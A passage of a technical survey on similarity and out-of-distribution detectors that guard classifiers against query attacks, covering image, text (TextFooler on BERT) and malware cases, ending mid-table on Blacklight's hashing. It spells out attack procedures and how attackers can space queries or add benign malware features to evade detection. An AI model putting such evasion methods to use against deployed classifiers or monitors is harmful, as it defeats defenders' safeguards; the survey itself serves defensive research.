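# Similarity and Out-of-Distribution Detection Against Adversarial Queries: Limits in Images, Text and Malware

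## Adversarial queries and the two kinds of detector

Similarity detection and out-of-distribution detection are two methods for protecting a machine-learning classifier from attackers who query it repeatedly to find an input it gets wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as photographs into "dog" or "truck", or program files into "malware" or "benign". Many companies keep the model on their own servers and offer access through an interface, as Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition do for images. Users send an input, called a query, and receive an answer, but they can't see the model's parameters. An attacker uses the answers to a series of queries to learn how to change an input so that the classifier mislabels it.

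The changed input is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it although it keeps its original meaning or function. Research on images replaces "keeps its meaning" with a limit on the size of the change. If f(x) is the classifier's label for an original image x, then x′ is an adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the bars measure the distance between the two images and ε is the perturbation budget. The limit stands in for a human judgement: a dog with small perturbations is still a dog, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, put it. Distance is a poor guide to whether an altered program still works. For malware, Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, therefore require that a check of the malicious function gives the same result before and after the change, while the classifier's answer moves from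 malware to benign. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, which is harder.

A query attack searches for an adversarial example using only the classifier's answers to repeated queries. The number of queries it needs depends heavily on what those answers contain. Score-based attacks receive a probability or confidence score for the classes, while decision-based (label-only) attacks receive just the label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the difference on a classifier for ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. They picked a random wrong label for each image and counted queries until the classifier returned it. The median attack took 11,550 queries with scores for every class, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and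 about 2.7 million with the top label alone. The attacks succeeded on at least 90% of images in all three settings, so hiding the scores greatly slowed the attacks but did not prevent them.

Attacks now need fewer queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that three score-based attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier had success rates of 99.8% to 100%, with medians of 50 to 116 queries. The comparison with 2018 is loose, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels, and Ilyas and colleagues attempted targeted attacks, which are harder. Even so, a defender cannot count on having thousands of queries in which to notice an attack.

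### What an attack sends

Label-only attacks show the pattern most clearly. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes one that later work on defences commonly uses as a test. Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants the classifier to give it any other label. The attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, which the attacker can make by blending the dog with random noise until the label changes. The attacker then runs a binary search, first sending the image halfway between the noisy one and the dog. If the label is still wrong, the search continues in the half nearer the dog, and otherwise in the other half. For an image of CIFAR-10's size, fewer than twenty such queries bring the attacker very close to the decision boundary, the surface at which the label changes.

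At the boundary the attacker has to find out which way to move. To do so, the attacker sends B slightly different copies of the current image xₜ, each shifted by a tiny amount δ in a random direction uᵢ, and records φ = +1 where the label is wrong and φ = −1 where it is right. The average

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δuᵢ) uᵢ

points roughly into the region of wrong labels. The attacker takes a step along v, halves the step until the new image still gets a wrong label, and runs another binary search back towards the dog. Repeating the round brings the mislabelled image closer and closer to the original.

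In the published settings, B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number, so the directions alone take about 2,250 queries over ten rounds. The shift δ equals the current distance from the original divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each variant is a near-duplicate, about one three-thousandth of that distance from the image it varies.

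The score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues sends pairs of images on opposite sides of the current one and weights each direction by the score, which extracts more information from each query. Some other score-based attacks try random directions instead of estimating the direction of steepest change, but Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that these also sample points near the current image.

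Chen, Carlini and Wagner give two reasons why successive queries are similar: each round changes the image only slightly, and a label alone gives so little information that the attacker must sample nearby images to learn anything. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger claim. It calls similarity a "fundamental invariant" of query attacks because the finished adversarial example must lie within ε of the original, so the attacker must send at least two similar images. This does not quite follow, because the attacker already knows the original's true label and may never submit it. The similarity comes from the local search for a direction, and an attacker who found a direction by other means would produce much less of it.

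In the extreme case, a zero-query attack, the attacker trains a substitute model locally, builds the adversarial example against it, and sends the real classifier only the finished example. Chen, Carlini and Wagner state that their defence cannot detect this, and no method that depends on a sequence of related queries could. A detector that checks whether a single query looks unusual can at least examine the example when it is submitted.

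### The parts of a stateful defence

A stateful defence stores past queries and judges each new query against them. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe such defences as four parts placed around the classifier. A feature extractor h turns the query into a representation in which distances are meaningful, for instance a short list of numbers or a set of hashes. The query store holds the representations of past queries, up to some capacity. A similarity procedure measures how far the new query lies from its nearest neighbour or neighbours in the store. Finally there is the response, which Feng and colleagues call the action function. In its simplest form the rule is to flag a query x if some stored query q satisfies

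‖h(x) − h(q)‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the defender sets. A query that meets the condition has caused a collision, and the defence then rejects it or closes the account that sent it. Without a collision the query goes on to the classifier, which answers as usual. The store keeps the query in both cases.

These parts depend on assumptions about the attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner keep a separate store for each account and close the account after a collision, because they assume that new accounts cost the attacker something. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has many accounts and internet addresses. Against such an attacker, only a store shared by all users makes sense.

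An out-of-distribution detector compares the query with a description of the training data or of normal traffic. The defender can prepare this description in advance, and the detector may not need to store queries. The literature does not clearly separate defences that store queries from those that don't. For example, of the six defences that Rashid and Such list as stateful or closely related, two keep no query history.

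### The two hypotheses

Each kind of detector relies on an empirical hypothesis. The similarity hypothesis is that queries from the same attack resemble each other more closely than legitimate queries do. The out-of-distribution hypothesis is that attack queries differ from the data the classifier receives in legitimate use.

The description of HopSkipJumpAttack above is good evidence for the similarity hypothesis, at least for image attacks designed without a detector in mind. The case for the out-of-distribution hypothesis is more indirect. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that a classifier performs well on data from the distribution it has learned, so adversarial examples, which it mislabels, must come from a different one. They checked this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical records, using a statistical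 test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They found that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to reveal a difference.

That finding does not by itself provide a working detector. As Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, the test needs a batch of suspicious inputs and cannot identify individual adversarial ones. Their argument also concerns finished adversarial examples, whereas most of an attacker's queries are part of the search for one. The difference they found may also be specific to particular attack methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) built new attacks that evaded all ten of the single-input detectors they studied, including some by Grosse and colleagues. They concluded that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic.

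Either hypothesis can be true without the other. In the invented log below, each query has two features, which both lie between 0 and 10 in normal data. The similarity detector flags any query within 0.5 of an earlier one. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags any query with a feature outside the normal range.

| No. | Sender and query | Features | Distance to nearest earlier query | Similarity detector | OOD detector |
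|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer, photo of a dog | (2.0, 7.0) | none | pass | pass |
| 2 | Customer, car-park camera | (6.0, 3.0) | 5.7 | pass | pass |
| 3 | Customer, same camera a second later | (6.1, 3.0) | 0.1 | flag | pass |
| 4 | Attacker A, start of search | (4.0, 5.0) | 2.8 | pass | pass |
| 5 | Attacker A, nearby variant | (4.1, 5.0) | 0.1 | flag | pass |
| 6 | Attacker B, heavy alteration | (14.0, 1.0) | 8.1 | pass | flag |
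| 7 | Attacker B, another heavy alteration | (1.0, 15.0) | 8.1 | pass | flag |
| 8 | Customer, scanned drawing | (12.0, 12.0) | 10.6 | pass | flag |

Attacker A makes tiny changes to an ordinary image, so the queries resemble each other and look normal. Attacker B makes large and varied changes, so the queries look strange and are unrelated to each other. An attacker who next sent (9.0, 9.0) would set off neither detector. Legitimate customers' queries can also cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a fixed camera, which are naturally near-duplicates, as an example of benign traffic that a similarity detector may flag. The drawing is unusual but not an attack. A defender therefore has to test each hypothesis separately, on the traffic and attacks that the classifier will face.

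### Measuring success

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that a detector wrongly flags. In the log, each detector flags one legitimate query out of four, and no real service could tolerate a rate of 25%. For a similarity detector, Hooda and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the probability that two natural inputs fall within the threshold τ of each other, and the detection rate as the probability that an input and its perturbed copy do. In service, a new query can accidentally match any query in the store, so when the store is full the false-positive rate can be far higher than the rate for a single pair. The rate also depends on which queries the defender counts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner chose their threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order, but that rate may not hold for a car-park camera, whose images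 do not arrive in random order.

Li and colleagues use two measures for the attacks themselves. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks that the defence detects before they succeed, and query coverage is the share of an attack's queries that it flags. In the log, the similarity detector detects attacker A but flags only one of A's two queries. Coverage matters when the attacker can continue from another account after the first alarm.

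The defender ultimately cares about the attack success rate, which some papers call the evasion rate. This is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified. It means little without the query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may send per input. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a recent image attack, follows the usual practice of counting an attack as a success only if it finishes within the budget, and of including each failed attack in the average query count at the full budget.

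The choice of attack matters just as much. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports success rates for standard untargeted attacks on the same image classifier, ResNet-50, with a budget of 10,000 queries and no detector. Square Attack succeeded 81% of the time, SimBA 43% and Bandits 25%. If Bandits also had a 25% success rate against a defence in that setting, the defence would have had no effect.

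Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million queries would cost about $2,400 at Clarifai's 2018 rates. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object to counting all queries equally, because a query that the classifier labels as bad content can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They designed attacks that send 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer such queries, though in some cases they send many more queries overall. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, extend the idea to attacks that give some queries more weight than others and minimise the weighted total. Collisions can be weighted in the same way, since an attacker may prefer sending a thousand safe queries to sending one that closes an account.

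All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knows, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists separately from capabilities such as the ability to send queries. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters, a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the training data. Carlini and Wagner instead classify attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of it, a limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how the defender trained it, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also knows its parameters.

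An adaptive attacker adjusts to both the detector and the classifier. Rashid and Such reserve the term for an attacker with complete knowledge of both, but the attackers in Feng and colleagues' experiments start without knowing whether a defence exists and learn its threshold from the queries it rejects. Carlini and Wagner regard success against a zero-knowledge attacker as the minimum any detector should achieve.

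## Establishing what an attacker can change in each domain

An attacker who adapts to a detector still has to preserve the meaning or function of the original input. This limits the changes they can make, which affects how far apart their queries are.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish between the problem space, which contains the real objects an attacker edits, such as photographs, sentences and programs, and the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker may find a change δ such that the classifier would mislabel x + δ, but still needs a real object with those features. Researchers call finding such an object the inverse feature-mapping problem. The problem hardly arises for a photograph,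 because the attacker can write new pixel values straight into the file. But there may be no working program with exactly the features x + δ.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that any attack on real objects has to meet:

- Available transformations are the edits the attacker is able to make, for instance adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the object keeps its meaning or function.
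- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives routine processing before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues count an altered object's semantics as preserved if it gives the same result as the original on every test in a chosen set. A claim that altered malware still works is therefore only as reliable as those tests. The defender has most control over preprocessing, since a service that compresses every image or strips unused code from every program removes some of the attacker's options before the classifier runs.

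### Images

Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The steps are so fine that attacks usually treat the values as continuous numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker can change any value without affecting the others. Images therefore meet a condition that Pierazzi and colleagues prove sufficient: if a suitable change exists in feature space, the attacker can make it in the real object.

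Image research handles the semantics constraint with the perturbation budget ε. There are three common ways to measure the distance that it limits. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th value, then

‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change every value in the image by up to ε. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, so an attacker with an L2 budget can make large changes to a few values or tiny changes to many. The L0 distance is the number of values changed, regardless of the size of each change.

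Suppose that an attacker's next query shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 2 of the 255 levels. Each of the 3,072 values changes by 2/255, or about 0.0078 on the scale from 0 to 1. The new query then lies at these distances from the previous one:

L0 = 3,072, L2 = 0.0078 × √3,072 ≈ 0.43, L∞ ≈ 0.0078

If the attacker instead changes a single value from 0 to 1, all three distances are exactly 1. This change is more than twice as large as the first under L2 and about 128 times as large under L∞, but far smaller under L0. A viewer might notice a coloured dot after this change but would almost certainly not notice the first change.

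A budget therefore means little without the distance it refers to. Feng and colleagues tested stateful defences with L∞ versions of two score-based attacks, NES (from Ilyas and colleagues) and Square, and with L2 versions of four label-only attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack. A budget of 0.05 would be a modest limit for the L∞ attacks but an extremely tight one for the L2 attacks.

An attack that alters a physical object must meet constraints beyond a norm bound. One attack in Pierazzi and colleagues' comparison fools facial recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The colours must be printable, the attack must work when the wearer's head turns, and the frames must look like ordinary glasses. An attacker who uploads files to an online classifier faces none of these constraints, which is one reason image classifiers are convenient targets for query attacks.

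### Text

Text has no equivalent of a change too small to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that a reader can always tell two different strings of words apart. In one of their examples, a classifier's label for a film review switches from negative to positive when "film" becomes "films", a trivial but visible change.

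Research on text therefore sets a minimum similarity in meaning where research on images sets a maximum distance. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define an adversarial version X′ of a text X by

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where F is the classifier and Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. They add that people should still give the altered text its original label, that it should have the same meaning, and that it should read naturally. The formula captures these requirements only as well as the program that computes Sim can judge them.

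Their attack, TextFooler, became a standard test for text classifiers. It needs the classifier's confidence scores and works in two stages. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the original label Y falls:

I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without wᵢ)

If deleting the word changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. The ranking leaves out function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

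In an invented example, a classifier calls the review "The plot was dull and the acting was poor" negative with a confidence of 0.94. Removing "poor" lowers the confidence to 0.61, removing "dull" lowers it to 0.75, and removing "plot" lowers it to 0.93. These drops of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.01 are the words' importance scores, so the attack starts with "poor".

In the second stage, TextFooler looks for a replacement for the word. It represents words as vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and considers up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) It keeps candidates with the same part of speech, then discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.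 If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one among those that leaves the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence the most and moves on to the next important word.

In the example, replacing "poor" with "weak" might lower the confidence to 0.70, and replacing it with "needy" might lower it to 0.42 and change the label to positive. Each trial is a query that differs from the original review in one word out of nine. The number of changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Replacing "poor" with "superb" also changes only one word, but it reverses the meaning, and "the acting was needy" makes little sense even though "needy" is a synonym of "poor".

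Jin and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, a widely used language model, after training it to classify short film reviews averaging 20 words. The attack cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per review on average. On longer reviews, averaging 215 words, it changed only 6.1% of the words but needed 1,134 queries. When the same share of words was changed but the words were chosen at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%, so most of the attack's strength comes from the ranking. The ranking also produces a run of queries that are copies of one text, each missing a single word.

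These averages combine attacks in both directions, which may not be equally useful to an attacker. On a set of news articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real, which is what someone spreading fake news needs.

### Whether word substitutions preserve meaning

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to check 100 altered film reviews. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. On a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar, the altered reviews scored 0.91 for similarity to the originals. The researchers also listed some failures, including one where "testify" replaced "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another.

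Morris and colleagues asked a different question and got a much less favourable result. They thought that people might call two sentences similar merely because they differ in few words, so they asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that a valid attack should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which searches for substitutions by imitating evolution, averaged 2.70. In one text about a film, for example, "romantic ride" had become "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test, judges had to say whether a sentence was real or computer-altered, and they were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

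Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. Average ratings for meaning rose to around 4, but the attack's success rate dropped from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 85.0% to 13.9% on longer ones. Removing only the stricter rule on word similarity raised success on the longer reviews to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. Most of the original attack's success therefore depended on replacement words that were not close enough in meaning. But a strict threshold also rejects some good substitutions, so the low figures may understate what a careful attacker could do with synonyms.

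Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, show that one reason for the poor quality is that attacks often choose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. They examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that lists English synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Only 20.2% fitted the word's sense in the text, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" can replace it in "I highly recommend it".

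The kind of word vectors TextFooler uses produced even fewer synonyms. Among 30 candidates for a word, an average of 1.2 were synonyms in any sense of the word, and about 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of it. These counts were taken before TextFooler filters the candidates. WordNet is also a strict standard, since a replacement it doesn't list as a synonym may still keep a negative review negative. But Chiang and Lee also found that the usual filters miss many bad substitutions.

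Other human evaluations are more favourable to the attacks. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that annotators saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym substitution in 85% of original sentences and in 71% of sentences that its attack had constructed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022), which studies systems that answer questions about pictures, crowdworkers judged 82% of the time that a synonym-based attack had left the correct answer unchanged. These evaluations tested whether the right answer stayed the same, which is easier than preserving the whole meaning, because a review can lose most of its sense and still be recognisably negative.

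Which condition matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone submitting a plagiarised essay needs it to be grammatical as well as to pass the plagiarism checker. By contrast, Morris and colleagues describe people who share an illegal copy of a document and don't mind obvious alterations as long as they can read the contents. A defender should be cautious about any published success rate for a text attack if no human checked the altered texts, because some of the counted successes will be texts whose correct label has changed. The low success rates under strict rules apply only to word substitution, though. Morris and colleagues left open how well classifiers would withstand attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, and a paraphrase can share few words with the original.

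### Malware

Rashid and Such study malware classifiers that receive each program as a list of ones and zeros, each showing whether a particular feature is present or absent. A feature might be the use of a certain library, a request for a certain permission, contact with a certain network address or a certain API call, which is a request to the operating system or other software. The list has 10,000 entries for one of their Android datasets, 58,975 for the other and 22,761 for their Windows dataset.

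Attackers can't make small adjustments to such features. As Rashid and Such put it, an attacker cannot turn the API call CreateFile() into "CreateFile() + 0.05". The call is either in the program or not, and this also changes what the distances measure. Any feature that changes does so by exactly 1, so L∞ is 1 whether the attacker changes one feature or a thousand. Since 1² = 1, the L2 distance is simply the square root of the number of changed features:

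L2 = √L0

L0 is therefore the natural measure. L2 ranks pairs of programs in the same order as L0, and L∞ shows only whether anything has changed.

Many changes are also not allowed. Rashid and Such's rules for Android let an attacker add a requested permission but not remove one, because the program may need it. The attacker may add or remove API calls and network addresses, but removing them is harder because the program must achieve the same effect in a way the feature extractor doesn't record. For their Windows dataset, the rules allow only additions.

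These limits explain why attacks on malware classifiers so often borrow from benign software. An attacker who cannot safely remove what makes a program look malicious can instead add features common in benign programs to make it look harmless. Code from a real application is also more plausible than isolated fragments that serve no purpose. Pierazzi and colleagues only add code in their Android attack, and the added code never runs, so the malicious function is unchanged. An attacker who replaces a feature must also make sure the substitute does the same job.

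Rashid and Such applied three image attacks that ignore these rules, including HopSkipJumpAttack, to a malware classifier, then rounded the results to ones and zeros and reversed every forbidden change. None of the attacks ever evaded the classifier, because the corrections undid the changes that had moved samples across the decision boundary. Query attacks designed for malware, which add features from benign programs, do succeed.

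A program altered only in permitted ways may still fail to run. Rashid and Such cite earlier work in which a little over 60% of the adversarial examples produced under such rules behaved as expected in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs. Their own experiments change only the feature lists, so some of the evasions they count might correspond to broken programs. Evasion rates for malware therefore need the same caution as success rates for synonym substitution, because both may include inputs that no attacker could use.

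### Side-effect features

Changing a real program usually alters more features than the attacker intended. To add one API call, for example, the attacker may also have to add valid parameters for it and import other components that it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. An attacker who aims for x + δ actually gets

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

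where T is the sequence of edits to the program z. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels this result and the edited program satisfies all four constraints. The attacker doesn't choose η and often cannot calculate it in advance. It may make the program look more benign or more malicious, and the same added code can have different side effects in two different programs. In the image and text attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compare, η is zero.

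Side effects make it hard for a malware attacker to take a step of a chosen size. HopSkipJumpAttack can shift an image by a tiny, exactly chosen amount, but an attacker who adds a piece of a benign application to malware also has to add all the other features that piece contains.

Large steps can still be easy for the attacker, however. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked a well-known classifier, DREBIN, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version designed to spread its decisions over more features so that an attacker would have to change more of them. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and didn't have to search by queries. The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the classifiers had detected, except for apps on which the editing software crashed.

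Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than DREBIN did. But the apps that evaded the two classifiers were similar in simple statistics of the finished program, and most of these apps stayed within the range of benign software. The authors describe this comparison as qualitative, but it supports their conclusion that the number of changed features overestimates how much protection a defence gives. They similarly object to an earlier Android attack that allowed at most 20 changed features, because real attackers face no such limit.

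Because attackers mostly add features, defenders can get some protection from a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a program gains a feature. Adding benign code therefore cannot help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues note that such classifiers take considerable work to design, and that on Windows malware the classifiers had many false positives and detected 13% less on average. They also suggest that attackers might respond by adding a small malicious part to a benign program.

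### The same distance in an image and a program

Suppose that a malicious program has 60 of 10,000 possible features. In the next query the attacker adds code from benign applications that never runs, and this brings in 400 new features, side effects included. The distances from the previous query are

L0 = 400, L2 = √400 = 20, L∞ = 1

and the program does exactly what it did before.

An L2 distance of 20 would ruin a CIFAR-10 image. If the change is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each value shifts by 20/√3,072 ≈ 0.36, or about 92 of the 255 levels, and shifts of that size in random directions would obscure the dog with noise. If the change is confined to as few values as possible, 400 of them switch from one end of the scale to the other. Because the program has more features than the image has values, it is slightly fairer to divide each distance by the largest possible one,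 which is 100 for the program and about 55.4 for the image. The program has moved 20% of its maximum. Moving the image by the same share, spread evenly, would change every value by 51 levels, which is still glaring.

The table lists this step alongside others from the invented examples. It omits L2 and L∞ for text because they depend on how one turns words into numbers.

| Change from the previous query | Amount changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ | Meaning or function kept? |
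|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image: every value shifted by 2 levels | 3,072 of 3,072 values | 0.43 | 0.008 | yes |
| Image: every value shifted by 92 levels | 3,072 of 3,072 values | 20 | 0.36 | no |
| Text: "poor" becomes "weak" | 1 of 9 words | – | – | yes |
| Text: "poor" becomes "superb" | 1 of 9 words | – | – | no |
| Program: 400 features added in code that never runs | 400 of 10,000 features | 20 | 1 | yes |
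| Program: one essential API call removed | 1 of 10,000 features | 1 | 1 | no |

A small enough change to an image is guaranteed to preserve its content, while a large random change destroys it. Malware can break after the smallest possible change and still work after a very large one.

This difference matters for a detector that flags queries for being close together. If two altered images both lie within ε of the same original, the triangle inequality puts them within 2ε of each other. The attacker's constraint therefore keeps acceptable versions of an image close together, although early queries in a search may lie outside the budget. A similar bound holds for text if Sim is a cosine similarity. With Morris and colleagues' threshold of 0.98, two acceptable versions of a sentence must have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.98² − 1 ≈ 0.92 to each other, if the detector uses the same sentence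 encoder. Malware has no comparable bound. If two versions of a program each add 400 features that the other lacks, they lie 800 features apart, even though both still contain the features that the malicious function needs.

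## Choosing a measure of similarity between queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner rejected comparing each new query with the stored ones pixel by pixel. The attacker's limits keep acceptable versions of an image close together in pixel distance, but that distance is easy to inflate. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter and moves it an L2 distance of 2.77, more than six times as far as the two-level shift in the earlier example. A small rotation can have a similar effect. The defender would also have to keep a full copy of every image, which takes up storage and creates a privacy risk. Li and colleagues add that the comparison is too slow, since they needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one ImageNet-sized query with a million stored images.

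Detectors therefore compare shorter representations that ignore some kinds of change. A representation that ignores more kinds of change will match more of an attacker's queries with each other, but it will also match more of the customers' queries.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Chen and colleagues train a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers so that images that look alike end up close together. The training uses pairs of images. A positive pair is an image and an altered copy of it, which may be shifted, rotated, cropped, rescaled in brightness or contrast, or covered with slight noise. A negative pair is two different images. If eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a positive pair, and eⱼ and eₙ those of a negative pair, the training minimises

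L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term shrinks as the positive pair moves closer together. The second penalises negative pairs closer than the margin m, which they set to √10, and is zero for pairs further apart.

The choice of alterations in the positive pairs thus determines what the encoder treats as similar. Chen and colleagues tested the encoder against attackers who disguised each query with a random alteration. When the alterations moved an image by 2.32 in pixel distance, the encoder was hardly better than pixel distance, because the change was below the detector's pixel-distance threshold of 5.07. When they moved it by 5.10, just past that threshold, the encoder produced six to eight times as many detections as pixel distance did. But the encoder had seen the same kinds of alteration in training, so the test provides little evidence about other disguises.

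For each new query, the detector finds the k nearest stored queries from the same account and flags the new query if the mean distance to these neighbours is below a threshold. A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, which forces the attacker to spread queries further apart. A larger k also delays the first alarm, since the detector needs k stored queries to compute the mean. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50 because the threshold rose steeply up to about that value, then levelled off.

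A short calculation shows how this rule responds to an attack hidden among ordinary queries. Suppose that m of the k nearest neighbours belong to the attack and lie at distance a from the new query, while the rest are ordinary queries at a larger distance b. The mean distance is

(m·a + (k − m)·b) / k

and it falls below the threshold t when

m > k(b − t) / (b − a)

The table uses the illustrative values k = 50, b = 120 and t = 95.

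| Distance a between attack queries | k(b − t) / (b − a) | Stored attack queries needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 60 | 20.8 | 21 |
| 90 | 41.7 | 42 |
| 95 | 50 | never |

Increasing the distance between attack queries from 5 to 60 lets an attacker send only ten more queries before the detector raises an alarm. Most of the detector's protection disappears between distances of 60 and 95. Once the queries are as far apart as the threshold, they never trigger the alarm, however many the attacker sends.

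The rule also allows customers to repeat some queries. Someone who uploads the same photograph three times won't trigger an alarm if the third copy's other 48 neighbours are far away, but a camera that sends a nearly identical picture every second soon will.

If an account sends only attack queries, each query's neighbours are all close, and the detector raises the alarm as soon as there are 50 of them. The first published results, from Chen and colleagues, fit this. They ran two targeted label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary in small random steps, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries. The detector could hardly have raised the alarm more often, since it can clear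 the account's stored queries after each detection.

Both attacks nevertheless succeeded every time. The 2019 claim was that an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts for each adversarial example. The value of that protection depends on the price of an account.

### Matching hashed segments

If attackers can easily create many accounts, the defender needs one store of queries for all users, and detection with an encoder becomes too slow. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single store, Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds to check each new query, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds. Li and colleagues' own detector, Blacklight, took 4 to 8 milliseconds because it checks for exact matches between short codes instead of computing distances.

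Blacklight first reduces the 256 possible levels of each pixel value to a few coarse codes:

code = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋

Here q is the width of each step, normally 50, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The salt is a secret random number for each position in the image, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell where one code ends and the next begins. A small change to a pixel usually does not change its code.

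Blacklight then lays the codes in a row and slides a window along it, usually w = 20 values wide, one position at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping segments for a CIFAR-10 image. A cryptographic hash function turns each segment into a large number. Identical segments get the same number, but changing even one code gives an unrelated number. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest numbers as the image's fingerprint, and flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Keeping the highest numbers works like sampling the segments at random, except that two nearly identical images will mostly yield the same sample.

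In the toy version below, an image has eight values and a window covers three, so there are six segments. The fingerprint is the four highest hashes, and two images match if their fingerprints share more than two hashes. The hashes are invented two-digit numbers, computed without a salt.

| | Stored query | Attacker's variant | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
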